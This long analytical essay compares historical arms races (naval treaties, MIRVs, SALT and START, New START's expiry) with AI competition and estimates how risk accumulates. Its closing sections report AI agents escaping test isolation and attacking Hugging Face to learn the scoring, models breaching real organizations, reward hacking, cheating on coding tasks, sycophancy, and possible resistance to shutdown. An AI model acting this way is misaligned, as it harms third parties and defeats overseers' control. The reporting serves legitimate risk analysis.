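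Some governments exceeded the limits. Italy's *Zara*-class cruisers were more than 1,000 tons over, and several Japanese cruisers were also too heavy. Outsiders could count a ship's guns, but they had to estimate its weight. An extra 1,000 tons would make a cruiser of that size sit only about a foot deeper in the water.

### The London treaty of 1930

At London in 1930, the United States, Britain and Japan tried to close the gap by limiting smaller warships too. They also extended the battleship holiday through 1936 and agreed to dispose of nine more capital ships, though each could keep one of its own for training. NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* gives the new ceilings in tons:

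| Type | United States | British Commonwealth | Japan | Japan as a share of the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruisers with guns over 6.1 inches | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60% |
| Other cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |

Together, these ceilings gave Japan just under 70 percent of the American total, close to what it had wanted in 1921. The United States also agreed to delay its last three heavy cruisers, so Japan's actual share in that class would stay above 60 percent for several years. Even so, the treaty caused a political crisis in Tokyo. That November, an ultranationalist shot Prime Minister Hamaguchi, who later died of his wounds.

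France and Italy did not accept the new ceilings, so the other three powers added an "escalator" clause. Any of the three could exceed its limits if shipbuilding by a country outside the agreement threatened its security, and the other two could then expand in proportion. The clause protected Britain against a French or Italian buildup, but it also let countries outside the agreement force the limits upward.

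Designers soon built ships to the limits of the new categories. Japan's *Mogami*-class cruisers carried fifteen 6.1-inch guns, the largest caliber allowed in a light cruiser, and Japan later replaced them with ten 8-inch guns. The United States and Britain responded by building large light cruisers.

Ships of up to 600 tons were exempt, so Japan put as many weapons as it could on torpedo boats just below that size. One of them, the *Tomozuru*, capsized in 1934 because it was top-heavy. The London treaty did close one loophole in time by counting carriers of any size. The Washington treaty had not counted those of 10,000 tons or less, and Japan had begun designing one to fit.

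### The end of the ratios

The peace treaty of 1919 had forbidden Germany to have submarines and left it only a small surface fleet. In June 1935 Britain agreed that Germany could build a navy 35 percent as large as the British Commonwealth's. In NavWeaps' *Note from the UK Secretary of State for Foreign Affairs* (1935), the British government called the agreement "permanent and definite". Germany could build up to 45 percent of the Commonwealth's submarine tonnage, and up to 100 percent if it decided circumstances required it.

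The agreement had little immediate effect on the size of the German fleet. *Disarmament in Perspective* (1968), a California State College at Los Angeles Foundation study for the US arms control agency, notes that Germany would have needed many years to exceed the 35 percent limit. Hitler gained a way out of diplomatic isolation and a chance to divide Britain from France, while the British Admiralty wanted information about German construction. Germany had already broken the old rules by starting to build submarines and a battleship before the agreement was signed (Naval Gazing, 2019).

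A ratio was also a poor way to limit submarines, because the danger to British merchant ships depended on how many Germany had, not on the size of Britain's own small submarine force. Hitler renounced the agreement in April 1939. Germany blamed a British policy of encirclement in its memorandum, which is in the World War II Database.

Japan had already given notice on December 29, 1934, that it would withdraw from the Washington treaty, according to an exhibit list from the Tokyo war crimes trial catalogued by Cultural Japan. It demanded an equal ceiling for all three leading navies and walked out of a new London conference in January 1936 when the others refused.

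The United States, Britain and France signed a treaty without Japan that March. They dropped ratios and limited only the size and armament of each ship, according to the text in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*. They also promised to share details of each major warship at least four months before starting construction. Each could suspend its obligations in wartime, exceed the size limits if a country outside the treaty did so, or change its yearly building program if its security required it.

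The Second London Naval Treaty of 1936 lowered the limit on battleship guns from 16 inches to 14, but the limit would return to 16 if Japan or Italy did not accept the change by April 1937. Japan refused. Britain needed new battleships quickly and had already committed itself to 14-inch guns for five of them, so it ended up with smaller guns than the United States, which switched its next class to 16-inch guns.

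In February 1938 Japan refused to reveal its building plans. It was secretly constructing the *Yamato*, with 18.1-inch guns and a standard displacement of about 64,000 tons. That summer the other three powers raised their limit to 45,000 tons. They had to negotiate the increase separately because, as Navy General Board explains, the treaty did not raise the limit automatically.

### Did the treaties work?

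The historian Christopher Hall judges that the treaties successfully controlled competition in the strategic weapons of the time. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Naval Arms Control Wins* (1991) cites them as an example of how both sides can benefit. Before the conference, three large navies had been planning dozens of new capital ships. From 1922 until the mid-1930s, the only ones they started were two replacements that Britain was allowed to build. Takahashi Korekiyo, who was prime minister when Japan signed the 1922 treaty, wanted to spend less on arms and cooperate with Britain and the United States.

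Together, the 60 percent ratio, the ban on new bases and the width of the Pacific also left neither Japan nor the United States able to attack the other's home waters effectively. The arrangement therefore came close to strategic stability even though the fleets were unequal.

Costlow, an analyst at the National Institute for Public Policy in the United States, is much more critical. He argues that the treaties mostly confirmed cuts that governments already wanted and pushed competition into weapons the treaties did not limit. The Japanese government that signed the Washington treaty began to treat the United States as an inevitable enemy instead of a hypothetical one. Costlow also thinks the treaties made Western governments slow to rearm in the 1930s, which gave Japan a temporary advantage. A Japanese government document from September 1941 warned that American naval power would surpass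 Japan's after the following autumn, and that Japan would then have to surrender without a fight.

Two of these criticisms conflict, because if the treaties only confirmed what governments had already decided, they did not do much to weaken Western navies. The United States often built less than the treaties allowed, so the ceilings themselves were not limiting its construction. Costlow's best answer is that Congress delayed spending on ships because it expected further agreements to scrap them. The 1968 study similarly finds that public support for disarmament left American negotiators unable to threaten Japan with a renewed naval race in 1935 and 1936.

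Japan did fear decline in 1941, but the treaty limits had expired almost five years earlier. Its relative strength was set to fall because Congress had ordered a huge fleet in 1940, and an American oil embargo made its position more urgent. Without any treaties, the United States might have started that fleet sooner, or Japan might have come closer to American strength while Congress refused to build.

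Costlow and the 1968 study agree more closely on why the system ended. According to the study, naval limits failed once a signatory put empire ahead of economy. Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931 and China proper in 1937. A treaty designed to preserve the existing balance in the Pacific no longer suited Japan's leaders, and better rules on cruisers would not have changed that.

### Limiting a weapon that improves

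A tonnage limit restricts only part of a fleet's strength, because each ton can become more effective. Suppose one navy has 60 percent of its rival's tonnage. If its fighting value per ton grows by 5 percent a year and the rival's by 3 percent, it will have about 80 percent of the rival's strength after 15 years without breaking the limit. These growth rates are invented, but Japan was trying to make similar gains with its cruisers.

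Negotiators can also limit quality, as they did with gun sizes, but they have to choose which qualities to limit before they know which will matter. On December 10, 1941, Japanese land-based bombers, which none of the naval treaties had limited, sank two British capital ships off Malaya. One was the *Repulse*, which the Washington treaty had let Britain keep, and the other was the *Prince of Wales*, built with the 14-inch guns of the 1936 treaty.

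A quantitative limit works best if the thing it restricts remains the main source of strength until the parties can revise the limit. Battleships met that condition fairly well in the 1920s because they took years to build and served for about 20. The condition is harder to meet when one missile can carry several warheads, or when developers can train a better AI model with the same computing power.

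## Multiple-warhead missiles and Cold War arms control

The multiple independently targetable reentry vehicle (MIRV), which lets one missile send several warheads to different targets, is the hardest Cold War case for optimists about AI competition. These optimists often point out that the United States and the Soviet Union kept improving their nuclear weapons for four decades without fighting each other. MIRVs were added to existing missiles, outsiders could watch their tests, and the Soviet Union matched them within about five years. MIRVs still made the nuclear balance more dangerous, and the first agreement on offensive weapons did not limit them.

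### Why multiple warheads reward striking first

By the late 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other's society even after suffering a nuclear attack. Strategists call this condition mutual vulnerability, or mutually assured destruction (MAD). Second-strike forces are the weapons that would survive an attack and could be used to retaliate. As long as both sides have such forces, neither can expect to gain by attacking.

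MIRVs weaken this protection for missiles in fixed silos. Suppose two rivals each have 100 such missiles, and each warhead has an 80 percent chance of destroying a silo. An attacker that aims two warheads at each silo would destroy 96 percent of them.

| Warheads per missile | Missiles the attacker uses | Missiles it destroys | Destroyed per missile used | Attacker's remaining warheads | Defender's remaining warheads |
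|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 48 | 0.5 | 0 | 52 |
| 3 | 67 | 96 | 1.4 | 99 | 12 |
| 10 | 20 | 96 | 4.8 | 800 | 40 |

When each missile carries one warhead, the attacker uses up its whole force to destroy about half of the enemy's. When each carries ten, it uses a fifth of its force to destroy almost all of the enemy's. The danger arises even though the two rivals start with identical forces in every row. Each has a reason to fire first in a crisis because the other does too.

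Once a rival matched a country's MIRVs, both countries could gain by striking first, whereas the optimistic argument assumes that matching a new weapon makes it less dangerous. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, said privately in 1973 that having equally good or equally many MIRVs "just makes it a first strike world again" (Kieninger, 2016, *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*).

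The example leaves out submarines, bombers and the chance that the defender launches its missiles before the attack arrives. Even the 40 warheads that survive in the last row could destroy 40 cities. An attacker with a good exchange ratio therefore still couldn't expect a safe victory, but the ratio makes a crisis more dangerous if either government starts to think war is unavoidable.

### The logic of the ABM Treaty

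Missile defenses would add to the attacker's advantage. In the last row of the table, a defense that could stop 40 warheads would do little against an attack by 200, but it could stop everything the attacked country had left to fire back. A country that sees its rival building such a defense will want more warheads to overwhelm it.

President Johnson authorized the American MIRV program in January 1965 as a hedge against Soviet missile defenses and a cheap way to add firepower. *Preponderance Lost*, a chapter in a book about the arms negotiator Paul Nitze, describes the resulting missile, the three-warhead Minuteman III.

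The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of May 1972 allowed each country only two defended sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one. By giving up nationwide defenses, each government left its population exposed, so the other could rely on retaliation without endlessly adding warheads. The treaty also removed the main public justification for MIRVs, but the United States kept deploying them because Nixon and Kissinger wanted to preserve its technological lead.

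### The failed test ban

The United States first tested MIRVs in flight on August 16, 1968. Radar and satellites could follow such tests, but after deployment a silo looked the same from above whether its missile had one warhead or three. A ban would therefore be easiest to check before either superpower had tested enough to trust the weapon. Senator Edmund Muskie made this case in a speech in the Congressional Record, saying that each country could police the other's tests by itself but that deployed MIRVs would require detailed inspections on the ground.

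In April 1969 Senator Edward Brooke urged Nixon to propose a moratorium on MIRV tests. Gerard Smith, the head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wanted to go further and freeze missile launchers, MIRVs and missile defenses together. There was still time for a freeze, since by that June the United States had flown only seven tests of Minuteman missiles with MIRVs and planned 21 more over the following year. Smith's agency predicted that by 1978 the Soviet Union could fit eight warheads to each of its large SS-9 missiles. With 400 of these missiles, the Soviets could then aim 3,200 warheads at about 1,000 Minuteman silos.

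The Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed a moratorium. Their chairman, General Earle Wheeler, wrote in his 1969 *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (Wheeler)* that a test ban would limit technology, which he called "neither desirable nor feasible." Kissinger wanted to know who would gain from a ban and whether the Soviet Union could test in secret, according to the State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting* (1969).

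In April 1970 the United States offered to ban MIRV tests and deployment, but not production, and insisted on inspections that it expected Moscow to refuse. The Soviet Union offered to ban production and deployment, but not tests, and rejected inspections. Each proposal favored the country that made it. The Americans had almost finished testing and, under their own proposal, could have stored MIRVs for later use. The Soviet proposal would have let Moscow catch up in testing, while no satellite could confirm that American factories had stopped making MIRVs.

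In *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009), arms control specialist Michael Krepon describes further American demands, including inspections of Soviet anti-aircraft missiles and the dismantling of early-warning radars. He also quotes the memoirs of the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, who recalled Kissinger joking that Moscow was clever to propose banning something only the Americans had. A presidential advisory committee thought the United States could adequately monitor a ban on flight tests. In a document at the National Security Archive, it noted that Washington had never proposed such a ban without on-site inspections.

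Kieninger blames Nixon and Kissinger for the missed opportunity, but he acknowledges that nobody knows whether Moscow would have agreed to Smith's freeze. A ban in 1969 would have left the United States with some test data and the Soviet Union with none. Once the Americans completed their tests in the summer of 1970, a ban on flight tests alone would have preserved that American advantage, so Moscow had no reason to accept it.

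### Fixed launchers and multiplying warheads

The United States began deploying MIRVs in 1970. In 1972, it and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty and a five-year Interim Agreement on offensive weapons, known together as SALT I, after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. The Interim Agreement capped launchers, meaning missile silos and submarine tubes, because satellites could count them, but it did not cap warheads.

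The agreement allowed the Soviet Union 1,607 launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles and the United States 1,054. Nixon's government accepted the smaller number because the United States had MIRVs. Kissinger told senators in June 1972 that the American lead in warheads would last as long as the agreement, even if the Soviet Union deployed its own MIRVs.

The cap did little to restrict the American force. The United States had 1,710 missile launchers on land and at sea. By 1978, 550 of its ICBMs carried three warheads each and 496 of its submarine missiles carried about ten each. If each remaining missile is counted as one warhead, the same 1,710 launchers could strike about 7,300 targets.

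The Soviet Union tested MIRVs in the summer of 1973 and began deploying them in 1974. Its ICBMs were larger than the American ones, so each could carry more warheads. By the mid-1980s it had about 6,400 warheads on roughly 1,400 ICBMs. Like Britain with *Dreadnought*, the United States had introduced an innovation that a rival could also use, but this time the rival was better equipped to exploit it. Smith had warned in 1969 that leaving some weapons unlimited would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels", much as the naval treaties had diverted naval competition into cruisers.

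Kissinger came close to admitting a mistake on December 3, 1974, when he told reporters he wished he had "thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully in 1969 and 1970". In Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control* (1983), he wrote that multiple warheads had "doomed the SALT approach" by restoring the attacker's advantage even at equal numbers. He added that MIRVs had been the only funded program that could offset the Soviet missile buildup, and that his government had doubted Soviet missiles would soon be accurate enough to threaten American silos.

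The government understood the long-term danger at the time. Krepon points out that Kissinger himself sent Nixon a memo in July 1970 about the future vulnerability of American ICBMs. But the government preferred an immediate advantage, which it expected to last longer than it did.

By the late 1970s many Americans feared a "window of vulnerability" in which a Soviet strike could destroy most of their ICBMs. Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) finds that this fear helped persuade the United States to seek a new land-based missile, the MX, that could attack Soviet silos. Yet American bombers and submarines could still have destroyed more than 70 percent of the value of the Soviet economy, and Podvig concludes from Soviet records that Soviet missiles were less accurate than Americans had thought. Belief in a window of advantage can therefore influence policy even if the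 window does not exist. The MX carried ten warheads, which made it a more tempting target.

### From SALT II to the ban that never took effect

Negotiators next tried to limit the number of missiles with MIRVs. In Time's *The Detente Dilemma*, Kissinger recalls that in March 1974 the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev offered a limit of 1,100 American and 1,000 Soviet missiles with MIRVs. Kissinger thought the margin too small. Kieninger instead says the talks failed because Brezhnev insisted on equal limits. In November, at Vladivostok, Brezhnev and President Ford agreed that each side could have a combined total of 2,400 missiles and bombers, of which 1,320 could have MIRVs. The MIRV limit was only 9 percent below the 1,450 MIRVed missiles that the United States planned to have by 1983, according to a document in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library.

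SALT II, which Brezhnev and President Carter signed in June 1979, allowed each side 1,200 MIRVed missiles within the broader limit of 1,320. It also partly solved the verification problem. If a country had ever tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every missile of that type counted as having them, whatever it carried. Observers no longer had to see inside a silo, but the rule worked only because both countries still had to test new missiles in the open. The treaty also restricted the encryption of test data that the other side needed to check compliance.

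The US Senate never ratified SALT II, but both governments largely observed it until 1986. Some American intelligence analysts had projected that the Soviet Union would have as many as 14,000 ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s, more than twice the number it actually had. The limits probably account for part of the difference, so even loose ceilings may have prevented a larger buildup.

START I, signed in 1991, was the first of these treaties to require large cuts. It limited each side to 6,000 warheads, under its own counting rules, on 1,600 missiles and bombers, and gave inspectors the access that Moscow had refused in 1970. Inspections under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles had already shown how to distinguish similar weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors measured neutrons to tell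 the banned SS-20 missile from the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Verification had become much easier because both Soviet politics and the technology had changed.

In January 1993 Presidents George H. W. Bush and Boris Yeltsin signed START II, which would have banned MIRVs on land-based missiles. It allowed them on submarines, which an attacker cannot easily find. Russia ratified the treaty in 2000 but made its entry into force depend on the ABM Treaty. The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in June 2002 to build missile defenses, and Russia announced the next day that it no longer considered itself bound by START II.

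The United States later gave up land-based MIRVs anyway. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Multiple Reentry Vehicle Tests of Minuteman III Uncommon* (2020) quotes an analyst as saying that American ICBMs did not carry multiple warheads, although the air force still tested them that way. This made American silos less attractive targets, but it did not bind other countries, and a later president could reverse it.

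### The expiry of New START

New START, signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers, but it did not ban MIRVs. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed. Russia suspended participation in 2023 but promised to respect the limits. The treaty expired on February 5, 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without binding limits for the first time in more than half a century, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026).

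President Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year. In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, arms control specialists Lewis and Stein (2026) discussed reports of an informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months. But when a reporter asked whether the two countries had agreed to observe the old terms during talks, the White House spokesperson answered "Not to my knowledge" (Tandon, 2026, *Trump urges new nuclear treaty after Russia agreement ends*).

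President Trump wanted a new treaty that included China, which had at least 600 warheads and had been adding about 100 a year. China refused, arguing that its arsenal was on a completely different scale. The United States and Russia each had about 1,700 deployed strategic warheads and about 4,000 in total, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). Russia wanted any wider agreement to also cover Britain and France.

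A third competitor makes parity harder to define. Two countries can match each other's arsenals, but three cannot each match the other two combined. In November 2026 the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported that Trump, Putin and China's leader, Xi Jinping, had agreed at a summit in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks (Blinova's *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*). An agreement on that principle would not replace the expired limits.

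### Two readings of the Cold War

Political scientists such as Kenneth Waltz, Robert Jervis and Charles Glaser developed the theory of the nuclear revolution, which holds that secure second-strike forces make further competition pointless. A country that can already destroy its enemy after an attack gains nothing from matching every new weapon, so it can safely fall behind in numbers. Limits should also be easy to negotiate, because neither side gives up anything useful. This account of the Cold War best supports optimism about AI.

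Brendan Green challenges it in *The Revolution that Failed* (2020). He finds that between 1969 and 1979 American leaders invested heavily in counterforce, the ability to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons, and planned for a long nuclear war. In his account, they did not behave as if the nuclear contest had reached a stalemate. He calls the arms talks "a wildly popular show about nothing", with the possible exception of the ABM Treaty.

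Green thinks American leaders had reasons for this. Small technical changes could make submarines or silos vulnerable, and intelligence reports suggested that Soviet leaders might believe they could survive a nuclear war. American officials also doubted that a democracy could build more weapons than the Soviet Union, so they negotiated limits on numbers but not on technology. In *Competitive Arms Control* (2022), the historian John D. Maurer (not the Maurer who wrote on the Anglo-German race) argues that SALT drew support both from officials who wanted stability and from officials who wanted an advantage.

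Other research suggests that second-strike forces were less secure than they looked. Long and Green, in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, argue that American intelligence became much better at tracking submarines and mobile missiles than most analysts believed. In *The MAD Who Wasn't There* (2017), Green and Long find that Soviet leaders worried about the future survival of their own forces.

The political scientist Scott Sagan accepts much of Green's evidence but questions its implications. In a *Book Review Roundtable* introduced by Mahnken, he objects that Waltz, Jervis and Glaser were advising governments and knew that Washington ignored the advice. He would rather test whether counterforce made accidental war more likely, which depends on false alarms and other close calls. Sagan also thinks Green underestimates the armed forces' independence. American war planners defined "city"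 so narrowly that an order to spare Soviet cities would still have destroyed them, and civilian officials did not find out until the 1980s.

Some counterforce weapons may have added stability. American antisubmarine forces drove Soviet missile submarines back toward their own coast, which gave the United States more warning of an attack. Jasen Castillo, another contributor, thinks counterforce might have saved the United States from complete destruction but not from terrible losses. If so, it gave Washington little bargaining power and gave both sides a reason to strike early in a crisis. A review from the Arms Control Association also faults Green for leaving out Nixon's secret nuclear alert of October 1969, which was meant to frighten Moscow into helping on Vietnam and had no visible effect.

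Green is more convincing about how governments behaved, but the older theory better explains why neither side could use its advantages. The Cold War is therefore good evidence that no one has to win a technological contest. It gives little support to the claim that rivals will relax once they realize this, because the United States sought an edge throughout the period when a usable victory was least likely.

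### Which conditions carry over to AI

Several conditions that helped the superpowers manage their competition are weaker or missing in AI.

| Condition | How it helped in the Cold War | The position with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites | They could count silos and submarines | They can find large data centers but cannot see which models run there |
| Visible tests | New missiles had to fly many times in the open | A developer can test a model privately |
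| Secure second-strike forces | A lead in warheads could not prevent retaliation | Nuclear forces still protect a country's survival, but not its networks or companies |
| Slow deployment | The Soviet Union had years to respond to MIRVs | A developer can run many copies of a new model almost at once |

Fujimoto and Benz emphasize that nuclear inspectors could make physical measurements that other experts could check. No comparable measurement reveals what an AI system will do. They also note that private companies lead AI development and that the technology may change while diplomats are still negotiating.

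The SALT II counting rule suggests a simpler, partial substitute for inspecting software. An agreement could treat every large data center as able to run the most dangerous known model. But like the naval tonnage limits and the cap on launchers, this rule would restrict developers less and less as they learned to do more with the same chips.

Nuclear deterrence still applies if AI does not undermine it, but experts disagree about whether AI will. Some analysts want a separate form of deterrence for AI. Fujimoto and Benz cite a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states would sabotage any rival that made an aggressive bid for AI dominance. A government with missile submarines can wait until after an attack to respond, but sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds. A government relying on sabotage would therefore have to act on uncertain evidence about a program it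 could not fully see.

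## Estimates of how risk adds up in a long rivalry

The United States and the Soviet Union never fought a nuclear war, but they came close to one several times through accident or misunderstanding. A balanced contest in AI could be fragile in the same way. The total risk over several decades depends on whether the annual risk rises, falls or stays the same.

### Constant, falling and rising hazards

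The annual hazard, h, is the chance that a catastrophe happens in a given year if none has happened before. If h never changes, the chance of at least one catastrophe in n years is

1 − (1 − h)^n.

For small risks, multiplying the annual hazard by the number of years approximates the total risk. *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis* does this for nuclear war, where a risk of 0.1 percent a year comes to roughly 10 percent over a century. The table gives exact results for four invented hazards.

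| Annual hazard | Chance within 10 years | Within 25 years | Within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2%, constant | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| 1%, constant | 10% | 22% | 39% |
| 1% at first, falling by a tenth each year | 6% | 9% | 9% |
| 1% at first, rising by a twentieth each year | 12% | 38% | 88% |

*Nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk* warns that even a very low annual likelihood makes catastrophe nearly certain over enough years, but only if that likelihood is "nondecreasing". In the third row, the risk falls by a tenth each year, from 1 percent to 0.9 percent, 0.81 percent and so on. The total chance of catastrophe therefore levels off just under 10 percent, however long the rivalry lasts.

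The total risk levels off short of certainty only if the annual hazard keeps falling. If the hazard falls by a tenth each year but never drops below 0.2 percent, the total reaches 14 percent after 50 years and 22 percent after 100, and keeps growing. The same arithmetic applies to any lasting arrangement, including a treaty or a world with a single AI power. It counts against a balanced rivalry only if the rivalry's hazard is higher than that of the alternatives or harder to reduce.

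### State risk and step risk

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished two kinds of risk. State risk grows with the time spent in a dangerous condition, such as living on a planet that asteroids can hit. Step risk comes from moving from one condition to another, and going faster may not reduce it, just as running across a minefield twice as fast does not halve the danger.

Racing to build a decisive system is mostly a step risk, because the danger comes from building it. If the race has no finish line, the rivals face a state risk for as long as they distrust each other, and each new generation of AI adds a small step risk.

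Suppose the rivalry itself has a 0.2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and each of 100 successive AI generations has a 0.1 percent chance of causing one. If the 100 generations take 50 years, the total risk is 18 percent. If they take 10 years, it is 11 percent, because the rivals face the yearly risk for less time. But if haste doubles the risk of each generation, the 10-year total rises to 20 percent, so going faster is safer only if it does not make each generation much more dangerous.

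Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think risk adds up in a long rivalry. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study AI systems at each level of capability before better ones replace them. They also point out that the major risks from AI are not "one-shot", because even if the first AGI is safe, a more powerful successor might not be.

### Nuclear near-accidents

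Nuclear weapons provide the longest record of a rivalry that could end in catastrophe. The most dangerous known day was October 27, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. The crews of American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to a member of the submarine's crew, the captain thought war might have begun and ordered his men to arm the torpedo, but another officer talked him out of it.

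That same day, an American U-2 spy plane got lost over the Arctic and flew into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters tried to intercept it, and the American fighters sent to protect it carried nuclear air-to-air missiles. About an hour after the first plane strayed, a Soviet missile shot down another U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot. President Kennedy and his advisers had agreed four days earlier to attack the launch site if this happened, but Kennedy decided against it.

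Kennedy's advisers, most of whom at first favored invading Cuba, also did not know that Soviet forces there had battlefield nuclear weapons to use against an invasion. Americans learned of these weapons in 1992 and of the submarine's torpedo only in 2002.

Other near-accidents began with false alarms. In 1979 a training tape made American warning computers display a Soviet missile attack. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet duty officer, correctly judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was false. In 1995, after the Cold War had ended, a Norwegian research rocket set off an alert in Russia.

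These cases show that a stable balance of forces does not prevent accidents. People stopped them each time, which could mean that the safeguards were good or that the world was lucky.

### Estimates of the annual chance of nuclear war

In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Martin Hellman estimates the chance of a major nuclear war at about 1 percent a year. He borrows an engineering method that treats a disaster as the end of a chain of events and uses partial failures to estimate how often the whole chain might occur. He counts 66 years of nuclear deterrence, starting in 1955, and compares each year to a coin toss that landed on the safe side, though in 1962 the coin teetered on its edge first.

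His estimate of 1 percent a year stands for anything from a third of a percent to 3 percent. He considers 10 percent too high because the world would have had only about a one-in-1,000 chance of surviving 66 years. He considers 0.1 percent too low because it would mean that deterrence could last about 1,000 years before the risk became significant. One major crisis in 66 years implies about 15 in 1,000 years, and he doubts that the world could survive so many.

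The upper bound is much better supported than the lower one. The chance of 66 years without war is 52 percent at an annual risk of 1 percent, and 94 percent at 0.1 percent, so the absence of war is only weak evidence for choosing between those two rates. The choice therefore depends on how dangerous crises are. Hellman (2022), in *CMC at 60*, puts the chance that a crisis like the one over Cuba would become a full-scale nuclear war at more than 10 percent. But one such crisis every 66 years, with a 10 percent chance of war in each, gives an annual risk of only 0.15 percent. For major crises alone to produce an annual risk of 1 percent, each would need a 66 percent chance of ending in war. Smaller crises and other accidents could make up the difference, but Hellman has not measured their contribution.

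The people who managed the Cuban missile crisis disagreed just as widely. Kennedy put the odds of war between one in three and even, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put the risk of a nuclear exchange at one in 100.

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) models in more detail one path to war, in which the United States or Russia launches missiles because it wrongly believes it is under attack. The model combines the frequency of false alarms, the chance of a crisis and the chance that leaders would respond by launching. The alarm data came from the American warning system between 1977 and 1983, when operators held between 43 and 255 low-level conferences a year to assess possible attacks. More serious alarms occurred twice a year in three of those years and not at all in the other four.

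No leader has ever launched missiles after a false alarm, so Barrett and colleagues had to estimate the chance that a false alarm would lead to a launch without any past cases. They first treated every probability from zero to one as equally likely, then updated on the record of false alarms. After n alarms without a launch, the average estimate is 1/(n + 2), or about 8 percent after ten alarms. When there have been few alarms, the estimate depends heavily on the starting assumption.

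| Assumption | Average annual risk | Median | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders might believe a false alarm at any time | 2% | 0.9% | 0.02% to 7% |
| Leaders would believe one only in a crisis | 1% | 0.3% | 0.001% to 5% |

If the hazard stayed constant for 50 years, the total risk would be 1 percent at the lower end of the first interval and 97 percent at the upper end. Barrett and colleagues also assume that Russian systems work much like American ones and that alarm rates have not changed much since 1983. They say that some of their inputs are probably too high, but that leaving out other causes of war could make the total too low.

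Neither study is precise enough to support a forecast. Both also assume a constant hazard for practical reasons; Hellman does so because nobody can predict when the next crisis will come. As a result, neither can show whether the risk between nuclear rivals was falling over time, which matters most for the comparison with AI.

### Competition and corner-cutting

In his 2025 chapter for Perry World House and RAND, Brundage argues that competitors cut corners on safety. Besides shorter testing times, he cites the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, under which each company may relax its safeguards if others do. He also points to inadequate security. Leading companies expected to build extremely capable systems within months or years, while independent experts thought the companies were years away from being able to keep out sophisticated state hackers.

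Brundage accepts that companies might test models faster partly because they have become better at testing. But he argues that if this were the whole explanation, they would also fix more known problems before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered users excessively, and widely used coding systems cheated on their tasks. These failures are reasonable evidence of haste but weaker evidence that rivals caused it, because a company with no competitors might also release a flawed product to earn money sooner.

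Brundage also expects the hazard to rise as AI systems become more capable. In 2025 the strongest argument that a system was safe was that it was not capable enough to do much harm, and he thought that argument would soon fail. He lists four kinds of crisis that could follow: a war that automated systems escalate before people can intervene, an attack to stop a rival's AI program, an AI-assisted biological attack or cyberattack, and loss of human control over an AI system. The superpowers had years to develop ideas and habits that kept nuclear deterrence fairly stable, but AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months.

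### The incidents of 2026

Brundage's expectation that more capable systems would cause more serious failures looked better supported a year later. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test of their hacking skills. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board. About 700 of them joined the attack, and METR concluded that their main aim seemed to be finding out how the test's scoring program worked.

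Later that month Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured tests, with some breaches as early as April, according to Anadolu Agency. One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. In September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites over the summer.

The known causes of these incidents point first to error, so the incidents do not prove that racing is dangerous. Any company can misconfigure a test, whether or not it has rivals. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the reports on the Hugging Face attack as evidence about training, not competition. Developers reward AI systems for achieving a measurable result, and the systems sometimes knowingly break rules to get the reward. A monopoly that used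 the same training method would have the same problem.

Blaming the incidents on racing would require evidence that managers skipped precautions to keep up with a competitor, or that incidents became rarer when competition eased. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work after the incidents, so competition did not make them ignore the danger completely. Racing may still have contributed by bringing capable agents into use before anyone had learned to contain them. The incidents are therefore better evidence that the hazard rises with capability than that rivalry causes it.

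### Losing control of AI

Rendall and colleagues argue that, besides the familiar dangers of falling behind and starting a war, an AI race adds the danger that people could lose control of AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. Even without hostility to people, a system whose goals differed slightly from what its designers intended might resist being switched off and take resources that people need, because survival and resources help with almost any goal.

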